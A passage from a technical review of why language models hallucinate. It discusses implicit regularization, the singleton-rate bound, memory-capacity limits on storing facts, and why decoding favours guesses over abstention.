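To find out why, Lu and colleagues measured how much the model's drawing of one symbol depended on the part of the noisy image where that symbol would appear. The dependence was strong from early in training, so the model was drawing each symbol almost independently of the others. In the transformer, it weakened later as accuracy rose. Both networks could take the whole image into account, so they attribute the bias to training and not to the architecture. The bias is clearly explained for the brackets, because any two positions in a row are statistically independent and the rule shows up only when the model considers the whole row.

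An invented citation similarly combines plausible parts into something false. However, a model could in principle learn the bracket rule, whereas who wrote which paper is an arbitrary fact. Language models also choose each token based on the earlier ones, so they don't draw the parts independently. In addition, the diffusion models made most of their errors before they had fitted the training images, and made fewer as they memorized more. They favored simple solutions, but they were not choosing among solutions that fit the training data exactly.

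### Facts stored as a geometry

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) found that models can store facts by giving each item a position in space, with related items close together even if they never occurred together in training. This differs from associative memory, in which a model stores facts like entries in a phone book and learning one pair reveals nothing about others.

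In one study, researchers trained transformers to memorize networks of up to 50,000 points, made of many separate paths that start at one central point. The training data listed which points were neighbours and, for 75% of the paths, which first step led to the path's far end. The models then named the first step for the remaining paths with up to 100% accuracy. Finding that step one neighbour at a time would have taken up to ten steps in a row. In the trained models, the two ends of a path already lay close together, even when the training data contained only pairs of neighbours.

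Here the nearness led to correct answers. But if a model stored economists this way, two who had never written together could still lie close to each other because they shared co-authors, and the model might then name them as co-authors of an invented paper. Noroozizadeh and colleagues mention that storing facts this way may lead a model to hallucinate associations, but they didn't test it.

They also argue that the usual explanations don't account for why the models learned a geometry instead of a lookup table. The models had enough capacity for a lookup table, and small versions learned one when the researchers froze the items' positions. On small networks, gradient descent could find the lookup table in two steps, while the geometry took about 100. For sparse networks, the lookup table is at most about twice as complex as the geometry by the measures they used.

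Noroozizadeh and colleagues also object to Huang and colleagues' account. The nuclear norm matters when the training data leave cells of a table empty, as they did with the languages of three Parisians. A model that memorizes a complete list of neighbours has no empty cells to fill, yet the geometry still appears. They allow that the nuclear norm may still have some effect, since the data don't fully determine the scores. In a simpler two-layer model, they trace the geometry to a preference for the broadest patterns in the network of links, but they have no full explanation for transformers. Their evidence comes from abstract symbols and from small to mid-sized models.

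Premise 3 is therefore better supported as a description of what models do than as a consequence of premise 2. Models give unseen cases answers of the right kind, and they extend associations to people they have no evidence about. Implicit regularization provably causes this in a one-layer model whose training data contain a consistent link. In larger models, weight decay and the word representations from pretraining also contribute. For a title that no pattern predicts, the theory gives no reason to prefer one candidate over another.

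## Facts seen once or never

Low-rank bias works by extending patterns, so it cannot explain false answers about facts that follow no pattern. A statistical argument can explain them, and it applies to any learning algorithm, whatever its implicit bias. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a version for models that generate statements without a prompt, and Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions and abstentions. Roughly, if a model's probabilities match its training text well, its error rate on arbitrary facts is at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

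### Judging statements and producing them

The argument starts with a task that looks easier than writing, in which a classifier labels a statement, such as "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1", as valid or invalid. Half of the test statements come from the training distribution $p$, which by assumption contains no errors. The other half come uniformly at random from $E$, the set of plausible errors. The set of valid statements, $V$, includes "I don't know".

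Any language model can do this job. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues proved that

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model outputs an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test statements it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The last term, $\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$, is the absolute difference between the probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to $A$, the set of statements the model accepts.

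The proof has two cases. First, suppose the model accepts a false statement. That statement makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as much. Second, suppose the model rejects true statements that make up 10% of the training distribution, and so 5% of the test. If $\delta$ is zero, the model also gives 10% of its probability to the statements it rejects. Each rejected statement gets at most $1/|E|$, so the valid ones get at most $|V|/|E|$ in total, and the rest of the 10% must go to errors.

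For birthdays, $|V|/|E|$ is small because each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". For true-or-false questions, the ratio is large, so this inequality is not useful.

### Estimating what the training data leave out

The next step is to work out how often the model misjudges statements about people whose birthdays were not in its training data. Nothing in training depended on those birthdays, so Kalai and colleagues treat them as if they were drawn at random after training finished. Whatever the model accepts or rejects, it then misjudges half of the test statements about these people on average. The inequality doubles the share of all test statements that these errors make up, which gives the missing mass, the probability that a new question has an answer that never appeared in training.

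The missing mass is the probability that a fresh example contains a fact absent from the training data. It can't be observed directly, but Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate it. If one training example is removed at random, its fact is absent from the rest only if it appeared exactly once, which makes it a singleton. The share of training examples whose fact is a singleton therefore estimates the missing mass. With $N$ examples, the expected values of this share and the missing mass differ by at most $1/N$.

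Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. The singleton rate, sr, is 20%. If questions follow the same distribution as the corpus, about one in five concerns a person whose birthday the model never saw. The theorem states that, with probability at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

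where $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question $c$. In this example the bound is $0.2 - 0.005 - 0.015 - \delta$, or 18% less any miscalibration. With 1 million statements it would be about 8%, and with 10,000 it would be vacuous, because the term for sampling error alone would be 0.9.

The bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner that memorizes every birthday in its training data. For everyone else, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks a date at random. In the example, its error rate is at most about 20%.

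This learner gives the correct birthday for all 20 million people mentioned once. Its errors all concern people who were never mentioned, and the number of singletons only indicates how many such errors to expect. So the bound is compatible with Feldman's argument that a good learner should memorize examples it has seen once. A real model that forgets some singletons will make additional errors.

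### Calibration and the other conditions

The analysis assumes that the training data contain no errors and that each fact can be written in only one way, which makes the problem easier than it is in practice. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates without these simplifications. The assumption that questions follow the training distribution matters more. Users should see more errors than the bound suggests if they ask mainly about obscure people, and fewer if they ask about Einstein.

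The facts must also be arbitrary. Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Their example is posts about who ate what for lunch, where and when. If many people eat the same lunch every day, a learner can pick up their habits and make fewer errors.

The most important condition is calibration, meaning that $\delta$ must be small. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. The theorem requires only a weak form of calibration, a match at one threshold. Even a model that gives every statement the same probability has a $\delta$ of zero, though nearly everything it writes is false.

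Training on next-token prediction tends to make $\delta$ small because a miscalibrated model has an easy way to lower its loss. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, give a simple derivation. Multiply the probability of every statement in $A$ by $1 + \alpha$ and rescale so that the total is 1 again. The cross-entropy loss changes by

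$$\log(1 + \alpha\,\hat p(A)) - p(A)\log(1 + \alpha)$$

and the slope of this at $\alpha = 0$ is $\hat p(A) - p(A)$. If the model gives $A$ a probability of 50% and the training distribution gives it 70%, the slope is −0.2, so raising $\alpha$ lowers the loss. At $\alpha = 4/3$ the two probabilities match and the loss is 0.08 lower. Gradient descent should find improvements of this kind if the network is flexible enough to make them, and none remain once $\delta$ is zero.

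The derivation uses the loss on the whole distribution of text, whereas gradient descent lowers the loss on a particular training set. The two losses stay close during a single pass over a huge corpus, since every batch is new to the model. Over many passes, they can move far apart. For example, Soudry and colleagues' image classifier became increasingly overconfident on new images as they kept training it.

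The evidence mostly suggests that real pretrained models are calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the pretrained model was well calibrated and the version after reinforcement learning was less so. But choosing among four options is a different task from generating statements. Kalai and Vempala argue that calibration over meanings is what matters, because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Old trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are calibrated word by word but mostly produce gibberish. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models are "remarkably calibrated" at the level of meaning too, although it tested them on only four datasets.

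### Models that escape the bound

A model that always answers "I don't know" never makes an error, and neither does one that only repeats random statements from an error-free corpus. Both are consistent with the theorem because they are badly calibrated. The first gives all its probability to a response that is rare in ordinary text, so its $\delta$ is close to 1. In the birthday example, the second gives all its probability to statements from the corpus, which make up only about 80% of new text. Its $\delta$ is therefore about 20%, which cancels the singleton rate.

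Both models have infinite loss on new text because they give zero probability to true statements they have not seen. But the repeater has the lowest possible loss on the training text, and a network with enough spare capacity and enough passes over its data could in principle approach that loss. Exact fitting thus tends to undermine the calibration that the statistical argument relies on.

The bound implies that a model can't both match the distribution of text closely and avoid errors about arbitrary facts unless its training data cover nearly all of them. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that looks up answers in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know" would not hallucinate.

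Adding abstentions to the pretraining text would not remove the conflict. People write "I don't know" when they themselves don't know the answer, and a calibrated model learns to abstain about as often as they do. It still has to respond to questions that it can't answer but people would have answered. It has to learn to abstain on those too in later training.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid errors by giving up calibration. They call a model innovative if it assigns any probability to statements outside its training data. Like Kalai and Vempala, they assume that true statements are rare and that the data give no reason to believe one unseen statement over another. Under those assumptions, an innovative model almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. If there are at least 10,000 unseen statements for every true one, there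 is a 95% chance that at least 99.8% of the probability the model assigns to unseen statements falls on false ones.

This covers a case that matters for overparameterized models. Suppose a model has fitted its training data exactly and assigns each unfamiliar person a single birthday with 99% confidence. In the 20% example, its $\delta$ is also about 20%, so Kalai and colleagues' bound drops to zero even though the model is wrong about nearly all of these people. Calibration is one reason a model makes statements that were not in its training data. Those statements are mostly false because the facts are arbitrary, even when the model is overconfident.

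### Experiments that vary the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The facts were film records with six entries: actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. Each model learned from 10,000 records, drawn with replacement, then generated 10,000 more. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0 to 50%.

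The slope is about one half rather than one. The theory allows this because miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate. If every fact is a singleton and only half of the output is false, the miscalibration $\delta$ must be at least about 0.5. Miao and Kearns found that the exact coefficients varied considerably with the model and the data, and they treat the bound as a qualitative guide.

They then fine-tuned four small language models, two from the T5 family and two versions of GPT-2, on invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. When the rate was lower, the models learned faster and consistently hallucinated less. Repeating a small part of the data reduced hallucination without changing the singleton rate, apparently by making the models less calibrated.

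These results support the statistical account, but they would also fit other explanations. The number of training examples was fixed, so a lower singleton rate meant more repetition and fewer distinct facts to learn. A model with too little storage would also do better on such data. The bigram models are further limited because they can't represent a whole film record and may join an actor from one film to the director of another.

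In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on larger models and also counted the new statements that turned out to be true. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b to propose a material's formula from its elements, its properties and a partial description of its crystal structure. They defined a singleton as a set of elements that occurred in only one training example, and varied the singleton rate from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. They tested the models on materials added to the database after the training snapshot.

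Both models found more of the new materials as the singleton rate rose. On held-out materials from the same snapshot as the training data, gpt-oss-20b produced more correct formulas and more false ones. When Uzunoglu and colleagues repeated the second stage of training for three or five epochs, calibration error grew with the singleton rate, and the number of discoveries stopped rising.

They also partly controlled for repetition. In one test, every training set had 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 sets of elements, and only the share of singletons changed, from 0 to 40%. Discoveries still increased. They did not report the same control for hallucinations, and a set of elements is a looser unit than a single fact, so this result is indirect evidence for the bound.

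Models can make correct discoveries in chemistry because chemical facts are not arbitrary. Uzunoglu and colleagues replace the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely with a "frontier" of candidates, each of which has a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true. The expected ratio of true to false statements from the frontier then lies between $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and $\beta/(1-\beta)$. If every candidate has a probability of one half, the model makes on average one discovery per falsehood. For a stranger's birthday, the ratio would be 1 to 364. The same difference exists between the inferences of Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned models, which inferred French correctly and Java without good grounds.

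### What the two accounts predict

Both the statistical account and the one based on implicit regularization predict errors about rare facts, but the statistical account doesn't require spare capacity or gradient descent. Even Miao and Kearns's bigram models, which only count pairs, produce well-formed false records.

The theorem can't explain why a model's inventions are plausible, because it takes the set of plausible answers as an input. It also doesn't predict which false answer will appear. Kalai and colleagues' near-optimal learner picks uniformly from the whole set, and Das and Srivastava's result would hold equally for a model that gave every stranger the birthday 1 January. Implicit regularization is a theory about which false answer the model produces. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the training data fixed and changing the optimizer or the way the model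 factors its weights. If the invented details changed while the error rate stayed about the same, the statistical account would explain the rate and implicit regularization would explain the details.

Citations are harder for the statistical account to explain. Kalai and Vempala note that a published paper usually appears in many places, such as its author's CV, the journal's website and several indexes. The singleton rate for papers should therefore be low, and the bound gives little reason to expect invented references, yet they were among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks represent such facts poorly. Both note that a database built from the same training data would be more reliable. The question about the economist's paper on loan repayment fits the theorem even less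 well, because the theorem assumes every question has a correct answer.

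## Limited storage for facts

Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity causes models to invent references. If so, a model is trained on the facts but cannot store them. This would reverse premise 1, because the model would have too little capacity for arbitrary facts and would fabricate as a result of compressing them.

Guo and Li (2026) formalized this idea in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, proving that even the best possible model accepts some false claims when its memory is limited. They assume a closed world, in which the training data contain every fact and all other claims count as false. This rules out facts that never appeared in training, which the singleton bound depends on, so a model with enough memory could avoid every error.

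### Facts in a Bloom filter

The starting point is the Bloom filter, a data structure from 1970 that records which items belong to a set without storing the items themselves. It consists of a row of bits, all 0 at first. To add an item, the software computes a few positions from the item's text and sets the bits there to 1. To check an item, it computes the positions again and accepts the item if all of those bits are 1. A Bloom filter never rejects an item that belongs to the set, but it sometimes accepts one that doesn't because other items have set the same bits. A longer row of bits makes these false acceptances rarer.

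In Guo and Li's version, the items are claims, such as "this economist wrote a paper with this title". There are $u$ plausible claims, of which $n$ are facts. The facts are a random selection, so nothing in a claim's content shows whether it is true, and they make up a vanishing share of the claims. The model gives each claim a score between 0 and 1 for its confidence that the claim is a fact. Let $\mu_K$ be the distribution of scores on facts and $\mu_N$ the distribution on false claims. The least memory that can achieve given error levels, in bits per fact, is then

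$$\min_{\mu_K,\,\mu_N} \text{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N), \qquad \text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where the minimum is over all pairs of distributions that meet those error levels. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another, and is zero if they are identical. A model with no memory of the facts has to score them like any other claim, and nearly all claims are false. Memory is the cost of moving the facts' scores away from that default.

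If a model accepts every fact and a fraction $q$ of false claims, the formula reduces to $\log_2(1/q)$. With 10 bits per fact, the model accepts one false claim in 1,024. If a fact has a million plausible alternatives, the model accepts about 977 of them. Each extra bit halves that number, so reducing it to one takes about 20 bits per fact.

Suppose a million titles are plausible for a paper by the economist, and 1,000 of them concern loan repayment. With 10 bits per fact, the model would accept about one false repayment title as hers. A birthday has only 364 wrong alternatives, so with the same memory the model would accept a wrong date for only about one person in three. Facts with many plausible alternatives need more memory, which may help explain why models invented references to papers in well-covered fields.

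### Why some false claims score as high as facts

Guo and Li proved that when log loss measures the errors, the best use of memory gives some false claims the same score as the facts. Log loss is $-\ln x$ for a fact with score $x$ and $-\ln(1-x)$ for a false claim. In the only optimal solution, every fact gets the same score $x^*$, a fraction $2^{-b}$ of the false claims also get $x^*$, and the rest get 0, where $b$ is the number of bits per fact. A user can't filter out the false claims that score $x^*$, because any threshold that lets a fact through also lets them through.

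With 10 bits per fact, the memory can rule out all but 1/1,024 of the false claims while keeping every fact. The model can score the ruled-out claims 0 without adding any loss. It has no information to distinguish the remaining claims, so it gives them all the same score. If training gives equal weight to the average loss on facts and the average loss on false claims, the best score for the remaining claims is 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%, and the two losses add up to about 0.008.

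If the model instead stored half the facts more precisely and dropped the rest, it couldn't distinguish a dropped fact from a false claim. A score of 0 on a dropped fact has infinite loss, so the model would have to give an intermediate score to everything it hadn't stored, including nearly all false claims. The best such score is 1/3, which gives a total loss of about 0.95, more than 100 times the loss from storing all the facts less precisely.

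The theorem guarantees that some false claims will get the same score as facts, but not that this score will be high. The 99.9% comes from weighting facts and false claims equally. If training weighted them by how common they are, with a million false claims per fact, the shared score would be about 0.1%. The model would still confuse the same false claims with facts, but it would not be confident that they are true.

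The choice of log loss matters too. Guo and Li also analysed models that simply accept or reject each claim, where rejecting a fact is an ordinary error with a finite penalty. With 10 bits of memory per fact, their formula gives a false acceptance rate of one in 1,024 if the model must accept every fact, but about one in 4 million if it may reject half of them, so forgetting some facts is worthwhile. But as the universe of claims grows, accepting any fixed share of the facts with no false acceptances would require memory that grows without limit.

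### Random strings and book numbers

To test the predicted scores, Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters as facts. The models had two layers and 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters. Every training step used all the facts and an equal number of fresh random strings as false claims. After 30,000 steps, many false strings scored in the same high range as the facts. The KL divergence between the two sets of scores was about 12% above the minimum for the losses the models reached. The estimated memory was close to 2 bits per parameter.

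The match was imperfect. When training put little weight on facts, both sets of scores spread out instead of gathering at one or two values. The gap to the minimum also grew to 40–45% when facts made up 30% of all possible strings, far from the sparse case the theorem describes.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with 2 billion parameters, on 10,000 facts. The facts were random 13-digit numbers in some runs and real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, in others. The false ISBNs had a real prefix and a valid check digit. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. A higher LoRA rank means larger matrices and more trainable parameters.

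| Models | Divergence above the minimum | Bits per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformers, random strings | about 12% | about 2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, rank 4 | 14–22% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, rank 2 | 14–22% | 0.27 |

In one of the ISBN runs, the model stored 3.44 bits per book. Even an ideal filter with that much memory would accept about one false ISBN in 11. Pretraining made the model learn faster but didn't noticeably improve the trade-off between memory and error.

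These experiments support the predicted pattern of scores better than the claim that limited memory causes fabrication. Guo and Li estimated the memory from the scores, so a small gap means that the models made efficient use of whatever they had stored, but it doesn't explain why they stored that amount. The models also learned from examples labelled as false, which ordinary pretraining text doesn't provide.

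### How many facts fit

The figure of 2 bits per parameter matches an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They generated biographies of fictitious people with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers, and trained models from scratch on these biographies. Specifying one of 300 universities takes $\log_2 300$, or about 8.2 bits. If a trained model gives the correct university a probability of one half, one bit of uncertainty remains, so the model has stored 7.2 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li added up such amounts over all the people and divided the total by the number of parameters.

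When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. This held for several architectures and for datasets describing 10,000 to 10 million people. The models could use the facts to answer questions, so they had not just memorized the wording. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines this estimate with Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter for random sequences to give a range of 2 to 4 bits.

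At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 16 billion bits. The biographies contain about 48 bits per person, excluding the name, so this is enough for more than 300 million people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. The full training text is still far too large to fit in such a model.

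Other work is less optimistic. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) also found that a model's capacity for facts grows in proportion to its size, but that reaching full capacity takes about 1,000 passes through the data. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, that work estimated that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters with 100 passes. That size is more than 100 times Allen-Zhu and Li's figure for Wikipedia and textbooks, although the two estimates cover different facts and assume different amounts of repetition.

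Repetition greatly affects how much a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times instead of 1,000. When seven-eighths of the training text was also junk, the capacity for useful facts fell by another factor of 20. If the same rates held for the 8-billion-parameter model, it could store details about roughly 8 million people instead of 300 million. Repeating each fact 1,000 times in the same mixture made up for most of the loss from junk, leaving capacity only 1.3 times lower than with 100 appearances and no junk.

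Models can fail on rare facts long before they run out of storage. Guo and Li describe an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 fictitious profiles. The largest model, with about 253 million parameters, got about 40% of answers right for people who appeared four times in training. A model with 7.2 million parameters got almost all of them wrong. Both produced well-formed but false profiles instead of leaving gaps. If each profile held about 50 bits, the set would take up 20 million bits, while the largest model could hold about 500 million at 2 bits per parameter. Too few repetitions seem a better explanation for its errors than a lack of storage.

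Guo and Li's theorem also covers this case, because it depends on how much information about the facts a model stored, whatever kept that amount low. But this case changes what the theorem implies for premise 1, because a model may have spare capacity overall and still store very little about the economist.

### Missing facts and poorly stored facts

Both a fact that never appeared in training and a fact that the model stored badly can lead to a false answer. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, proved a bound that separates the two. Suppose there are $N$ questions with $K$ possible answers each, and the correct answers are random. A model sees the answers to $M$ of the questions and has $B$ bits to store them. Its error rate over all the questions is then at least

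$$f\,\delta^*(r) + (1-f)\,\frac{K-1}{K}, \qquad f = M/N, \quad r = B/M$$

where $f$ is the share of questions seen and $\delta^*(r)$ is the lowest possible error rate on seen facts with $r$ bits for each. The first term comes from poor storage and the second from guessing on unseen questions. With 10 possible answers, perfect storage takes $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits per fact, so 160 bits can hold about 48 facts.

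Suppose there are 5,000 questions and the model has seen the answers to 500 of them. It could use its 160 bits to store 48 answers perfectly and guess the rest, which would give about 543 correct answers. Or it could spread the bits over all 500 seen facts, which would leave it wrong on 65% of them but give about 625 correct answers in total. A model that minimizes its average error would therefore do better to store many facts badly than a few well. Users could then no longer rely on the model for any set of facts.

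Wang and colleagues tested this by using LoRA adapters of different ranks to teach models made-up facts, each linking a random name to a digit. The table gives Qwen3-8B's error rates on facts it had seen in training, where random guessing would give an error rate of 90%.

| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
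| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

Every fact appeared 20 times, so the rise in errors must come from the number of facts sharing the same adapter. Another model stayed close to 90% throughout on names that were not in the training data. That model also did worse on questions worded differently from the training sentences. With 2,048 facts, its error rate was 5.2% on direct questions and 19.6% on paraphrases.

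These adapters were probably not full. The digits for 8,192 names amount to about 27,000 bits, and Guo and Li's rank-4 adapter stored about 34,000 bits on a model a quarter of the size. That adapter was trained for 80 passes through its data, whereas Qwen3-8B made only 10, so longer training might have removed many of the errors. Wang and colleagues treat the rank only as a rough stand-in for memory and don't equate it with $B$.

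Facts that follow from one another need less memory. In another test, each made-up fact determined the answers to about 10 questions. With 28,672 questions, the error rate was 56.3%, compared with 86.6% when every answer was independent. The improvement was smaller than the number of facts would suggest, since the structured set had only 2,868 independent facts but a higher error rate than a set of 8,192 unrelated facts (44.7%).

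### Rules and facts in the same memory

Language models also have to store grammar, arithmetic and other rules, and these may take memory away from facts. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, divide the information that a trained model $W$ holds about its training set $S$ into three parts:

$$I(W;S) = I(W;\Theta) + I(W;B \mid \Theta) + I(W;K \mid \tilde Z)$$

Each $I$ is a mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Here $\Theta$ stands for the rules, $B$ for the arbitrary facts (no longer the number of bits), $\tilde Z$ for all true statements, and $K$ for which of them were in the training set. For example, if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. The two parent facts belong to the second term, and the rule that a father's mother is a grandmother belongs to the first. The third term,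 which Xu and colleagues call excess memorization, is a record of which true statements were in the training data, and it adds nothing to the model's knowledge of the world.

If a model can store only a limited amount of information, storing more about rules leaves less room for facts. Suppose a model has 10,000 bits for 1,000 facts and accepts all the facts as true. If rules take up 3,000 bits, each fact has 7 bits instead of 10, and the share of false claims that the model must accept rises from one in 1,024 to one in 128. Out of a million false alternatives to a fact, it must accept about 7,800 instead of 977.

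To test this, Xu and colleagues trained transformers on networks of fictitious entities and relations. They held the number of training facts constant and varied the number of rules linking them from 16 to 6,400. They set the score threshold just low enough to accept every true fact and counted the false facts that also passed. Models of the same size generally accepted more false facts when they had more rules to learn, and larger models accepted fewer. These results suggest that rules and facts compete for storage, but Xu and colleagues did not measure how much information went to each. Also, because the lowest-scoring true fact sets the threshold, one badly learned fact can raise the count greatly.

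They describe hallucination about random facts as "unwanted generalization", because confidence spreads from facts in the training data to false claims outside it. This resembles premise 3, but the cause is different. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, "Raul codes in Java" followed a pattern in the training data. The membership-testing theorem involves facts with no pattern, and false claims pass only because the stored information is not enough to separate them from facts. The theorem therefore does not predict which false claims a model will accept.

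### Do simple fits leave less memory for facts?

Guo and Li argue that implicit regularization toward simple solutions reduces the memory that a model gives to arbitrary facts. Several theories of generalization guarantee that a model will do about as well on new data as on its training data if its weights contain little information about the training set. Guo and Li infer that common training methods keep this information low wherever that doesn't raise the training loss much. Rules apply to a lot of text and reduce the loss most, so the model learns them first and uses the remaining memory for facts.

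Guo and Li, like Xu and colleagues, proved that rules and facts compete if the total information is limited, and Pan and colleagues measured how badly models do on rare facts. But the claim that implicit regularization limits the total is a conjecture. Guo and Li introduce its consequences with "if this line of reasoning is correct", and Xu and colleagues say that their bounds don't determine how training divides up a model's capacity.

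There are good reasons to doubt the conjecture. Under the generalization theories, storing little is enough for good performance on new data, but they don't establish that it is necessary. In benign overfitting, a linear model can store thousands of exceptions and still predict well, which is a counterexample to that necessity. Guo and Li's list of methods that limit memorization also includes weight decay, an explicit penalty.

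The conjecture also requires more than premise 2. Every exact fit reproduces a birthday that appears in the training data, so choosing among exact fits can't remove it. A preference for simplicity can reduce a model's storage for facts only if training stops short of an exact fit. Large-scale pretraining usually does stop short, but the theory of minimum-norm interpolation describes exact fits.

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, analysed a case in which both effects can be calculated. Most training labels follow a rule and the rest are random, and the model has to learn the rule and remember the random labels. A linear model with as many weights as input features could not do both well, however strong the penalty on large weights. Much larger models, equivalent to infinitely wide networks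 with fixed random features, could fit every random label as the penalty approached zero. One version did this almost perfectly while predicting the rule well. A stronger penalty could improve its predictions of the rule, but it made the model forget some of the random labels. The loss of facts in these larger models therefore comes from an explicit penalty.

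## Why models answer instead of abstaining

A model that has forgotten a fact, or never saw it, could still answer "I don't know". According to premise 5, it invents an answer instead because nothing in the fit marks that answer as unsupported. This is true of the text that readers see, but much of the evidence suggests that it isn't true of the model's probabilities and internal activity.

### From a flat distribution to a single date

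A model that spreads its probability evenly over all 365 possible birthdays still prints a single date, as does a model that puts 99% of its probability on one wrong date. Only the even distribution shows that the model lacks the answer, and the reader doesn't see it. To print "I don't know", a model must give those words a high probability, and spreading probability evenly over dates doesn't raise it.

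Decoding, the step that turns probabilities into text, also works against abstention. Suppose the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 1% and divides the other 99% evenly among the dates of the year. Each date has about 0.27%, so "I don't know" is the most probable complete answer. But the software picks one token at a time, and a date starts with its month. A month with 31 days has a probability of 8.4%, while the "I" of "I don't know" has only 1%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, starts with a month and then has to add a day. Random sampling produces a date 99 times in 100.

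Greedy decoding also hides how flat the distribution is. If one month is only slightly more probable than the others, the model names that month on every run and appears certain. Sampling several answers reveals the flatness, as it did when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different guesses at Kalai's birthday.

### A default answer for unfamiliar inputs

Researchers long expected neural networks to behave erratically on inputs unlike their training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that their outputs often drift towards a constant instead. It is roughly the output that would minimize the training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

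$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Under cross-entropy, $f^*$ is the frequency of each label in the training data, so if a classifier has ten equally common labels, its predictions drift towards 10% for each. The pattern held across three loss functions and eight image and text datasets, with some exceptions, such as images altered to fool the network.

Kang and colleagues base their explanation on low-rank bias. The weight matrices of a trained network respond mainly to a few directions that the training inputs share. An unfamiliar input lies partly outside those directions, so its signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, which are constants that the network adds regardless of the input. For a simplified class of deep networks, they proved that gradient descent with very small steps leads to weight matrices close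 to rank one, which means that each layer responds mainly to one direction. If an input's features don't overlap with that direction at even one layer, almost no signal reaches the output. They did not prove that unfamiliar inputs lack this overlap, but in their image classifiers the overlap shrank as the images became less familiar.

A question about an unknown economist is much less strange than a noisy photograph, because only her name is unfamiliar. If the mechanism carries over, only the contribution of her name should fade, and the model should give answers that suit development economists in general. That would resemble the example of the economists with shared and private features, but the experiments did not test anything like it.

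The drift can lead to guessing or to abstention, depending on what the network learned to predict. In one task, a correct label scored 1 point, a wrong label scored −4, and abstaining scored 0. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, however unfamiliar the image, because "abstain" was never the correct label in training. Kang and colleagues also trained a network to predict the reward for each option. With ten labels, the average reward for naming any label is $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.5$, which is worse than the 0 for abstaining. As the images became less familiar, this network's predictions drifted towards those averages, and it abstained more often.

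### Copying the labels of unfamiliar examples

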